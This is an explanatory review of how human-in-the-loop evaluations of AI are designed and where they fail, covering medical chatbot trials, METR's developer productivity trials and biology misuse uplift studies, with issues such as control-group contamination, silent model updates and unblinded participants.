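# Weaknesses of human-in-the-loop evaluation of AI in safety-critical settings

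## What human-in-the-loop evaluation is and what it is used to decide

A human-in-the-loop evaluation is a test of an AI system in which people's judgements or performance are part of the measurement. For example, doctors may grade a chatbot's medical advice, or members of the public may try to work out what is wrong with a patient with a chatbot's help. Other tests leave people out, such as benchmarks, in which a program gives the AI model a fixed set of questions and counts the correct answers. Human-in-the-loop evaluation matters most in safety-critical uses, where an error can kill, injure or cause other grave harm. In medicine, the important result is what happens to the patient, and that usually depends on how a person uses the AI's output.

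The phrase "human in the loop" also has an older and more common meaning. In law and engineering, it usually means a person who acts as a safeguard by approving, correcting or overriding an automated system while it is in use. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines this person as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", in contrast to a human "on the loop", who oversees the process as a whole, and to systems that run without any human involvement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to aviation, where the operator has to prevent accidents, to autonomous weapons, where someone has to authorise the consequential action, and to machine learning, where people's corrections become training data.

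When a hospital requires a doctor to check every AI suggestion, it puts a human in the loop but does not measure how well the doctor catches errors. Deliberately inserting wrong suggestions and counting how many the doctor catches would be a human-in-the-loop evaluation of this safeguard. Rules often require human oversight without requiring anyone to test it. Over forty government policies in the United States require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions, and Crootof and colleagues argue that regulators often place the human so carelessly that both the person and the larger system are bound to fail. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that having an overseer does not mean having reliable oversight.

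### Four designs

In the simplest design, experts, called raters, grade what the AI produces against written criteria, called a rubric. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test of this kind from 100 real consultations in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. For each case they listed what a doctor might plausibly do next, such as order a urine culture or start a particular antibiotic, which came to 4,249 options in total. A panel of 29 physicians then rated how much each option would help or harm the patient, giving three ratings per option and 12,747 overall. In many studies the raters read the AI's answers directly, but rating the possible actions in advance means that a new model can be tested without a new panel.

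Wu and colleagues found that following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. More than four fifths of the severe errors were omissions, so a rater who looked only for bad advice would have missed most of them.

A different design compares people who have an AI system with people who do not. In AI policy this is called a human uplift study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, use the term for any randomized trial, or similar experiment, that measures how access to AI affects human performance. They admit that the name is a misnomer, since some of these studies find no uplift. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios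 and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, or to a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally turn to at home, and mostly relied on internet search or what they already knew.

An average over a whole experiment can hide what people do when the AI is wrong, so some tests look at those cases separately. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its cited sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When physicians saw no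 support for the AI in the citations, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When a citation seemed to support the AI, they kept it in only 8 of 23.

Those numbers are small, and the convincing citations were not randomly assigned, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. The difference is still large, and it is not visible in the overall accuracy figure. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, or automation bias, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance. Chanda and colleagues used the mistakes their AI happened to make. Other experimenters deliberately plant or select wrong outputs, which are called seeded errors.

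Some trials take place in real workplaces, where the participants are doing their jobs. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports one at Penda Health, a company that runs clinics across Nairobi. Penda's clinicians already had automatic, rule-based reminders that helped them follow national guidelines on some common conditions but could not handle the variety of everyday practice. Penda then introduced a tool that used a language model, and the clinicians reviewed its output and made every clinical decision themselves. The clinicians were therefore in the loop in both senses, because they were the safeguard and their work was part of what the study examined.

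### Why testing the model alone is not enough

These designs spread quickly once chatbots reached the public. The search for *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of health research, went back to 2016, but all 71 included studies date from 2023 or later, with six from 2023, 32 from 2024 and 33 from 2025 up to July. Randomized trials have also multiplied. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* covers 73 in medicine, with 24,150 participants in total but a median of only 100 per trial.

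Part of the push came from researchers who thought the field was wrong to focus its tests on the model alone. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers: what the model can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects the wider systems around them. Most evaluation had covered only the first layer. At a June 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review of current practice in which most evaluations examined the model in isolation. She cited aerospace safety engineering as a better example. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) adds that many of the harms people worry about, such as manipulation and over-reliance, build up over repeated exchanges,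 so a test of single answers will not find them.

The best evidence that this matters comes from the experiment by Bean and colleagues. When given the full written scenarios, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those participants' odds.

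The transcripts show how the difference arose. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the symptoms. Participants also left good suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants' final lists were hardly better (38.7% correct).

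Tests without human users did not predict any of this. On medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the scores were higher than those with real people and correlated only weakly with them.

The models in that experiment date from 2024, so 34.5% is not a reliable forecast for current ones. Involving a person also doesn't always make the result worse. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those who didn't. But with newer models there is still some gap between how the model performs alone and how a person performs with it. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues,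 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans, some of them with GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but they often left out valuable recommendations the AI had given them, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. So whether AI helps, and by how much, seems to depend a good deal on who is using it and for what, which a benchmark score does not show.

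Testing models with users can also change how the models compare. In *ChatBench* (2025), a 25-point gap in accuracy between GPT-4o and a much smaller model shrank to 5 points in one set-up when people answered the questions with the models' help. A buyer who looked only at the models' scores without users might pay for a difference users would barely notice.

The error can also make a system look worse than it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) ran a pilot that combined fixed prompts, red teaming (people trying to make the system break its rules) and field testing, in which people used the system much as they would in ordinary life. Annotators' labels fed into a risk score from 0 to 10. An application meant to discuss television series without spoilers scored 2.29 on fixed prompts and 3.58 in field testing, so it looked riskier with real users. A meal planner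 looked less risky with real users, scoring 6.30 on fixed prompts and 3.56 in field testing. The fixed prompts were few and the scores are rough, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted from the fixed prompts alone whether field testing would raise or lower the score.

Benchmarks are still useful because they are faster and cheaper than recruiting people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users or other stand-ins while a design is still changing, and real participants for systems close to deployment. This division seems sensible as long as nobody treats the stand-ins as equivalent to real people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably lack much of the bias, fatigue and variety of real ones.

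### What is inherited and what is new

The comparison method and the reporting checklists both come from clinical trials, which assign people to groups at random, give one group the treatment, and compare the results. The concern with over-reliance comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey, which combined findings from aviation, medicine and the military and explained over-reliance by how people divide their attention. Bainbridge had described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practised and less alert its operator is when they have to step in.

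Some of the difficulties are new, or at least much worse. An older diagnostic aid gave a single prediction or risk score, which someone could check against what happened. A language model writes paragraphs, often with no single correct answer to compare them with, so scoring them needs expert judgement. Because it converses, its output also depends on what the person types. Two participants in the experiment by Bean and colleagues sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care.

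The treatment can also change during the study. A drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial, but a company may update its model halfway through, so early and late participants use different systems. The medical checklists don't help much because, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, even the versions for clinical AI assume a treatment that stays the same.

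### Validity and reliability

Researchers have standard terms for the ways a study can mislead. Construct validity is the degree to which a study measures what it claims to measure. It fails when raters give AI-assisted reports higher marks for being long and fluent, and the researchers conclude that the writers reasoned better. Internal validity concerns whether the AI system caused the difference the study found. It fails when members of the comparison group secretly use a chatbot. External validity is the degree to which the finding holds for other people, places and times. It fails when a hospital applies a result from practised AI users to staff who have never used such a tool. Reliability is the consistency of the measurement. It fails when two raters give the same answer different scores.

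A study can be strong on one of these and weak on another. Bean and colleagues assigned more than a thousand people at random, which greatly strengthens internal validity. But random assignment can't show whether someone with a real headache would describe it better than someone who has just read about one.

### The decisions that rest on these studies

A clinic may use such a study to decide whether to adopt a tool, and a health service to decide whether a chatbot should advise the public directly. Developers and governments want to know whether a model would give real help to someone planning a biological or cyber attack, and laws and company release thresholds already draw on evaluations of this risk. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people running them, and seven of the studies dealt with worst-case misuse. An organisation that plans to keep a person in charge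 of an AI system needs to know whether that person can catch its mistakes.

For a clinic, the dangerous error is overestimating how helpful the AI is, while for a developer worried about weapons it is underestimating this. A study design that counts as cautious in medicine may therefore be reckless in biosecurity.

People who design or judge these studies face the problems in roughly the same order. The first is choosing the participants, the comparison group and the version of the AI, followed by the tasks. The next is scoring, because expert raters disagree. To learn how people handle wrong advice, researchers have to make sure that some of the advice is wrong, which they do by seeding errors. They then have to work out whether the person or the AI caused a given failure, and whether the result holds in a real workplace. Finally, someone has to decide what the result permits.

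## Choosing the participants, the comparison group and the AI version

Much of what researchers learn from running these experiments is never published, because security and commercial secrecy keep some studies private and published ones often leave out what went wrong. So Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the American policy research organisation RAND, interviewed people who had run human uplift studies. They approached 53 experts and spoke to 16 in July and August 2025. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The researchers who ran three of the studies did not expect to publish them. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews include little from the firms that base release decisions on such studies.

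The team rated each problem by how much it stems from the nature of language models. An "LLM-intensified" problem is familiar from other trials, and the usual remedies still mostly work. An "LLM-transformed" problem is also familiar, but the usual remedies fall short. An "LLM-native" problem has little or no precedent. Two authors made the ratings and a third settled disagreements, so the ratings are only informed opinion. Six of the problems concern the participants, the comparison group and the AI version.

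| Problem | Validity it threatens | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Participants stand in for someone else | External | Intensified |
| Skill with AI varies and grows | Internal and external | Transformed |
| The control condition is hard to define | Construct | Transformed |
| Control participants get hold of AI | Internal | Transformed |
| The model changes during the study | Construct and internal | Native |
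| Participants know which group they are in | Internal and external | Transformed |

### Stand-in participants

Researchers often have to use substitutes for the people they want to study. Those who study misuse cannot recruit real bioterrorists, so they rely on students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are quite different. In other fields the obstacle is cost. One interviewee used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

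An experiment with software developers suggests that a stand-in may not give even roughly the right answer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and completed 246 of them. For nearly all of these tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

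Two earlier experiments found that AI made developers 21% and 56% faster, but they used artificial tasks and people without years of experience in the code. Within METR's trial, the slowdown was also larger on the kinds of task that developers knew best. The subgroups were small, so this is only moderate evidence, but it suggests that a trial with students could find a benefit that experienced staff would not get. In a misuse study, the error could go either way, since nobody can compare the volunteers with real attackers.

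A report's conclusion may be about lawyers when its participants were law students. Readers can often spot this mismatch by comparing the conclusion with the description of the participants. Paying professionals to take part fixes the mismatch but usually means a smaller sample.

One interviewee suggested using phased product launches instead. A company often can't give a new tool to everyone at once, so those still waiting can serve as the comparison group. This costs little and involves real users. But it works only if the launch order is unrelated to who would benefit most, and it doesn't help with studying attackers.

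### Skill with AI

The results of a language model trial also depend on how skilled its users are with AI. The interviewee from an AI company expected someone who had never used generative AI to gain little from it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. A trial with beginners may therefore underestimate how much the same model will help people a year later. Differences in skill also threaten the internal validity of a small trial, because the AI group may happen to contain unusually skilled or unskilled users.

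This skill is hard to measure. In METR's trial, 93% of the developers had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them worked with. The researchers gave them basic training and then checked whether more practised users did better. Up to 50 hours of experience with Cursor made no clear difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI, which suggested that the slowdown might disappear with enough practice. After publication, a second developer said they had misreported their experience and had really used Cursor for more than 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, so correcting this one questionnaire answer reduced the apparent speedup among users with more than 50 hours from about 25% to about zero.

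A published report gives weak evidence of participants' skill with AI if it says only that they were "familiar with" AI tools, or counts their years of use without testing what they can do. Researchers can screen for skill, balance it between the groups, train everyone or adjust for it in the analysis. Screening shrinks the pool of participants and makes them less like the public. Training takes time. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave all 153 participants four hours of training before the experiment began, a total of more than 600 person-hours. Trained participants are also a poor guide to how an untrained public would do. For a misuse study, though, training seems the cautious choice, since a determined attacker would presumably practise.

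### What the comparison group may use

The gain a study measures depends on what the control group is given. Some researchers allow the control group only basic internet search, while others give it human experts or different software. Even control groups described as having "no AI" can differ, because ordinary tools now contain AI. Becker and colleagues banned code completion that used language models but allowed search engines, which sometimes use AI themselves. Hong and colleagues blocked AI search summaries with firewalls. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries.

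This threatens construct validity, because the comparison may not represent the alternative that matters for the decision. If a hospital's doctors already search the web with AI summaries switched on, a control group without those summaries does not reflect how the doctors work now, and the hospital would overestimate what a new chatbot adds.

The choice is harder for a developer assessing misuse. Giving the control group last year's model shows only what the new one adds. Suppose success on some dangerous task rises from 20% to 30%, then 40%, then 50% over three generations of models. Each study would show a gain of 10 points, and none would show the total gain of 30. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A control group with no AI would show the total gain but not how much the latest model contributed.

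It is a warning sign when a report says the control group had "internet access" or "usual resources" but doesn't mention AI summaries or assistants. Stating exactly what was allowed takes almost no effort. The interviewees also wanted standard sets of permitted tools for common settings, which would make studies easier to compare, but research teams would have to agree on these sets and keep updating them. A single study can answer both questions by adding a third group, so that one control group has existing AI tools and the other has none, but this requires 50% more participants.

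### Control participants who use AI anyway

Contamination happens in an AI trial when people in the control group use AI, which they can do by opening a chatbot on their phones. One interviewee expected much more cheating of this kind than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. A related problem is spillover, which happens when people in the AI group share what they have learned with colleagues or classmates in the control group.

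Contamination of the control group reduces the measured gain. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 40%, a true gain of 20 points, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate is then 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%, so the measured gain is only 15 points. The measured gain equals the true gain multiplied by the share of the control group that obeyed the rules, assuming that everyone in the AI group uses the AI and that the cheaters benefit from it as much as the AI group does.

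Losing 5 points from the measured gain makes a small trial much more likely to miss a real effect. With 110 participants (the median size in the interviews) split evenly, a standard calculation gives about a 65% chance that a true 20-point gain will be statistically significant. If a quarter of the controls cheat, the chance drops to about 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, researchers would need about 80 people per group without cheating and about 150 with it. A developer assessing a weapons risk could easily read the resulting null finding as reassurance.

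This kind of contamination shrinks an effect but doesn't reverse it, so it can't explain why METR's developers were slower with AI. Becker and colleagues also checked for it directly, and found AI use in 3 of the 54 screen recordings they examined from tasks where AI was banned. At least one case looked accidental. The check was part of a laborious exercise in which people labelled 143 hours of video by hand.

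Locked devices prevent some cheating, but they cost money, stop people from working as they normally would, and can't control what happens at home. Hong and colleagues supplied Chromebooks with AI sites blocked, and 4 of their 76 control participants still admitted in an exit survey to occasional AI use. Such surveys are cheap, and they probably work better if participants are promised that nobody will be penalised for admitting AI use. Even then, the number who admit it is best treated as a minimum.

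Researchers then have to decide what to do with control participants who admit to using AI. If the participants who were struggling were the ones who turned to AI, removing them will leave a control group that is better than average, and the measured gain will again be too small. Researchers can instead keep everyone and divide the measured gain by the share who complied. In the example above, dividing 15 by 0.75 gives the true gain of 20 points. This only works if the researchers know the real share.

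Incentives affect both how likely participants are to cheat and how realistic the study is. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for good answers, which gave them little reason to cheat. The researchers still couldn't rule out AI use outside their own platform. Removing the reward for success also makes the study less realistic, because real professionals and attackers care whether they succeed.

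To limit spillover, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way people influence each other. This could mean assigning everyone in a class or clinic to the same condition. The study then has to be larger, because ten doctors who work together provide less independent evidence than ten who have never met.

A report deserves suspicion if it says the researchers told the control group not to use AI but doesn't say how anyone checked. Checking matters most when participants worked at home or over several weeks.

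### A model that changes during the study

This is the only one of the six problems rated "native". An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study described how it happens. When the team began planning, publicly available models could run code and install tools. Later, what was nominally the same model refused far more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version.

If the provider updates the model for everyone at once during the study, the comparison between the AI group and the control group stays fair, but the result applies to a mixture of two versions and may not hold for either one alone. If some participants get the update before others, the researchers may mistake a difference between versions for a difference between people. Both problems are more likely in longer studies.

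Some researchers deliberately let the models change to keep up with what people use in practice. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them during the trial. Zhang and colleagues added a new model halfway through, and 11% of participants used it. Researchers can manage known additions like these by comparing results from before and after the date, but they can't do this with a silent update because they don't know when it happened.

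If a report names only "ChatGPT", with no version or dates, readers cannot tell which version the study tested. The best remedy is for the provider to guarantee a fixed version until the study ends. But the researchers then depend on the company whose product they are evaluating, and the model may be out of date by the time they publish. A fixed version may also not suit every study. A clinic whose supplier updates its tool without notice might learn more from a trial in which the tool changed in the same way.

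### Participants who know they have the AI

Drug researchers can give the control group a pill that looks like the real one, but Zhang and colleagues point out that no placebo exists for a language model. Participants therefore know whether they have AI, and their expectations of it can change how they work. Someone who believes it will help may rely on it more, and someone who has just been refused it may give up sooner.

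Several of METR's developers said that being in the experiment had led them to overuse AI. It is unclear whether this affected the result, since those who reported using AI normally were also slower with it. The developers also misjudged how AI affected their speed. Before starting, they predicted that it would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. So a trial that mainly measures how much time people think they saved, or how helpful they found the AI, deserves little weight as evidence about performance.

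When a study is described as "blinded", it also helps to check who was blinded. Researchers can keep the people who assess and analyse the results from knowing which group each result came from. Hong and colleagues did this by having two coordinators collect and mix coded samples before assessment. This stops assessors from favouring one group, but it requires extra staff and doesn't change the participants' expectations.

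Whether the effect of those expectations counts as an error depends on the purpose of the study. Doctors who adopt an AI tool will also have opinions about it, so a hospital may want to include the effect. A company that wants to know what the model itself contributes, or how it compares with a model from another study, needs to exclude the effect, but nobody currently has a good way to do that.

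### When people refuse to work without AI

All of these remedies depend on enough people agreeing to work without AI. METR's experience suggests that such people are getting harder to recruit. After the first trial, one developer said they would be unlikely to join another because they didn't want to give up AI on half their work.

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with much the same design. It had 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By the following February, METR (2026) had concluded that the data did not reliably show how much AI was helping. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

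The intervals were wide, but the missing developers and tasks were a more serious problem. More developers were declining to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was banned.

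The tasks that entered the trial were still properly randomized, but developers had already removed many of those on which AI would have saved the most time. The trial therefore measured AI's effect only on the remaining tasks, which mainly weakens its external validity. Internal validity also suffers when developers abandon tasks after learning that they can't use AI, because the completed tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable.

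METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have been part of the problem. Developers also often did something else while an AI agent worked, which made it hard to report how long a task had taken.

A survey avoids the refusals because nobody has to give anything up. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, while median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. But the survey had its own selection problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. It also relied on self-estimates like those the first trial had shown to be badly wrong. METR's own staff,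 who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates of added value than any other group.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries. If the figure is roughly right, paying people to work without AI will be expensive. METR adds that trials may become more expensive over time anyway, as the extra effort of doing the tasks without AI grows.

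Open-source programming is rarely safety-critical, but the same thing could happen with doctors once they depend on an AI tool. Those who depend on it most would probably be the first to decline a trial, yet a hospital would most want to study them before relying on them to catch the tool's mistakes. Readers of a report could notice this only if the researchers recorded how many people declined, why, and how much work participants abandoned in each group.

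### Whether established methods are enough

Kulveit and colleagues, who want far more AI evaluation to involve people, respond to a general version of these worries, that people differ so much in skill, motivation and strategy that the results will be noisy and hard to reproduce. They reply that research with human subjects has long had ways of handling this. Each participant can work under both conditions, and researchers can recruit enough people, describe them clearly and follow standard protocols. On cost, they suggest shared platforms and hired recruiters, which clinical trials already use.

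Having each participant work both with and without AI is a good way to handle variation between people. METR's trials did this with developers, so a fast programmer could shorten the times in both conditions. Standard protocols would also help with vague control conditions and unnamed model versions. Kulveit and colleagues largely concede that differences in skill with AI are a problem. They call such skill a particularly important confounding variable and say that learning to measure it is a good place to start.

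The reply is weaker against errors that push every result in the same direction. If a quarter of the control group cheats, a larger sample will just give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure, 15 points. The listed methods also do nothing about silent model updates or participants who know they have the AI.

METR ran into trouble with the design in which everyone works both with and without AI, because it asks every participant to give up AI for part of the time. Kulveit and colleagues propose a first benchmark in which people work on real issues from open-source projects, some with AI and others without it. The benchmark would need volunteers from much the same population as METR's, and some of them would also have to work without AI.

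METR has considered allowing each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or on none. This would stop developers from choosing tasks based on whether they might have to do them without AI, but it would probably put off even more of the people who rely on AI, and the design has less statistical power. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments might persuade more people to take part. METR could also set the tasks itself, so that nobody could hold back the ones where AI helps most. But the developers would then no longer be doing their own real work, which was the main advantage of METR's first trial.

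## Designing the tasks: written problems, prepared cases and real work

When researchers set the tasks themselves, their choice of task can decide the result. Two studies from February 2026 tested whether language models help novices with biology that someone could misuse to make a weapon. Both compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, and both used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The novices with AI were several times more accurate in the study that used written problems, but they were no more likely to finish the work in the study that took place in a physical laboratory.

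### Written problems in biology

Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of biology questions and coding tasks. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English literature and film, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. The longest task had a 13-hour limit.

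The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. It compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two conditions, so it is larger than the ratio of the accuracies. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. This is a big improvement, a little more than threefold, but the novices with AI still got more than four fifths of the answers wrong. The scores were low partly because the marking was strict. On many questions, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones.

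AI alone often did better than the novices who were using it. On a set of questions about molecular biology methods, the best model scored 49% by itself, while the novices with AI scored 25%. On another set, the scores were 61% and 42%. In a study of misuse, the novices' average is therefore not an upper limit on what a novice could score with AI, since anyone who had copied the best model's answers would have beaten it.

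The novices with AI also beat human experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the extra time may explain some of the novices' advantage.

The study is also limited because ten people gave nearly all the written answers. Each of them worked both with and without AI, but their habits are still weak evidence about novices in general. The researchers also added a model midway, which matters less because it made no significant difference to the results.

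Some of the answers were also online. A few participants found questions from two of the sets posted in full, so the researchers stopped using one of those sets, Humanity's Last Exam, early. Novices with AI beat the best model working alone most clearly on that set, by 28% to 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions, but the leaked questions could also explain the result.

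On one long virology task, AI gave no clear advantage. Participants scored 58% without it and 53% with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers had given everyone the published paper on which the task was based. They think this removed the part where AI would have helped most, because participants had to understand a paper rather than find the right literature. The evidence is weak, since only about 15 people did the task and the instructions accidentally left out something that the scoring criteria covered. But it suggests that the choice of starting materials alone can remove most of a measured benefit.

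### Similar work in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a working laboratory over eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The tasks used harmless materials but resembled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, had to work out which materials they needed, and could try as often as they liked.

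The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had assumed from pilot work that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. About 150 people would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, and at that rate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting success by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

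Specialists had misjudged the difficulty too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in many fields, came much closer with 8% and 16%. Only 17 virologists took part, so the comparison is rough. But it is plausible that people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it is for beginners, which would make them poor judges of a task's difficulty. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies, or more time for participants to finish.

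The trial gives more information about partial progress. Participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed the step.

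Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after the trial because completion was so rare. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%, but the interval still includes no benefit. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices somewhat, and the trial was too small to tell how much.

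The laboratory tasks also differed from the real job. Hong and colleagues supplied the premises, equipment and materials, split the workflow into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. No participant had to join the stages into one continuous project, so even those who completed all three core tasks had not shown that they could carry one out. In other ways the trial was harder than the real job. Participants couldn't ask anyone for help or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined person could take longer. It is hard to say whether these differences made AI look more or less useful. If AI is especially good at planning a project or finding suppliers, the trial left out some of the tasks where it helps most.

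### Why the two results do not contradict each other

A written question tests whether someone can find or work out the right answer. In the laboratory, people also had to carry out the work by hand, notice when something had gone wrong, and try again. AI could help a lot with finding the answer but only a little with these other tasks.

Suppose a job has a planning stage and a manual stage. AI raises the share of people who get the plan right from 60% to 90%. One in ten people with the right plan then completes the manual stage, with or without AI. A written test of the plan would correctly show a gain of 30 percentage points. A laboratory trial would also correctly show a rise from 6% to 9%, which a study of 153 people could not reliably distinguish from chance.

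The records of the laboratory trial partly support this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video is better than text for showing how to do something by hand. But manual skill was not the only obstacle, since models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA assembly task. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

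Comparing the multiples from the two studies directly is also risky. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded at growing cells, so AI could not have made success on that task even twice as likely. On written questions with 5% accuracy without AI, a twentyfold improvement was possible. The laboratory estimate does appear smaller than the one from the written problems, but some of that difference comes from how hard the tasks were without AI.

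Which result matters more depends on the threat. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, points to a case neither covers, in which a novice designs the work with AI and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The manual obstacles Hong and colleagues found would then largely disappear, and the written results would be the better guide. For someone working alone at a bench, the laboratory trial is closer to reality.

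It may still underestimate what AI can do for such a person. In an essay for METR (2026), a researcher who helped to run the trial notes that it measured the model's abilities combined with the participants' skill in using them. People may be slow to learn to use AI well, and other developers may need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. For example, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, although those who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

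For now, most published evidence on this risk comes from written tests without human users. The research group Epoch AI reviewed how eight AI companies assess biological risk and found that public benchmarks were the most common method in the companies' recent reports. Models had quickly reached top scores on these benchmarks, which almost always leave out many complications of real work. Newer tests have the same gap. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests how well models plan one kind of laboratory work, acknowledges that it does not directly measure whether the models improve results in the lab.

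Written tests are better at ruling out a danger than at establishing one. If a model can't answer the questions, it probably won't be much help in a laboratory either. Companies could rely on this argument while models scored below experts. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, and a high score doesn't show whether a model would help in a laboratory, so someone has to run a more expensive study to find out.

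### Prepared medical cases

Medical researchers often use prepared cases, or vignettes, which are written or recorded cases assembled for a test. A vignette is more realistic than an exam question because the participant has to decide what to do for a particular patient. It also puts no patient at risk, and researchers can compare participants' answers because everyone gets the same case.

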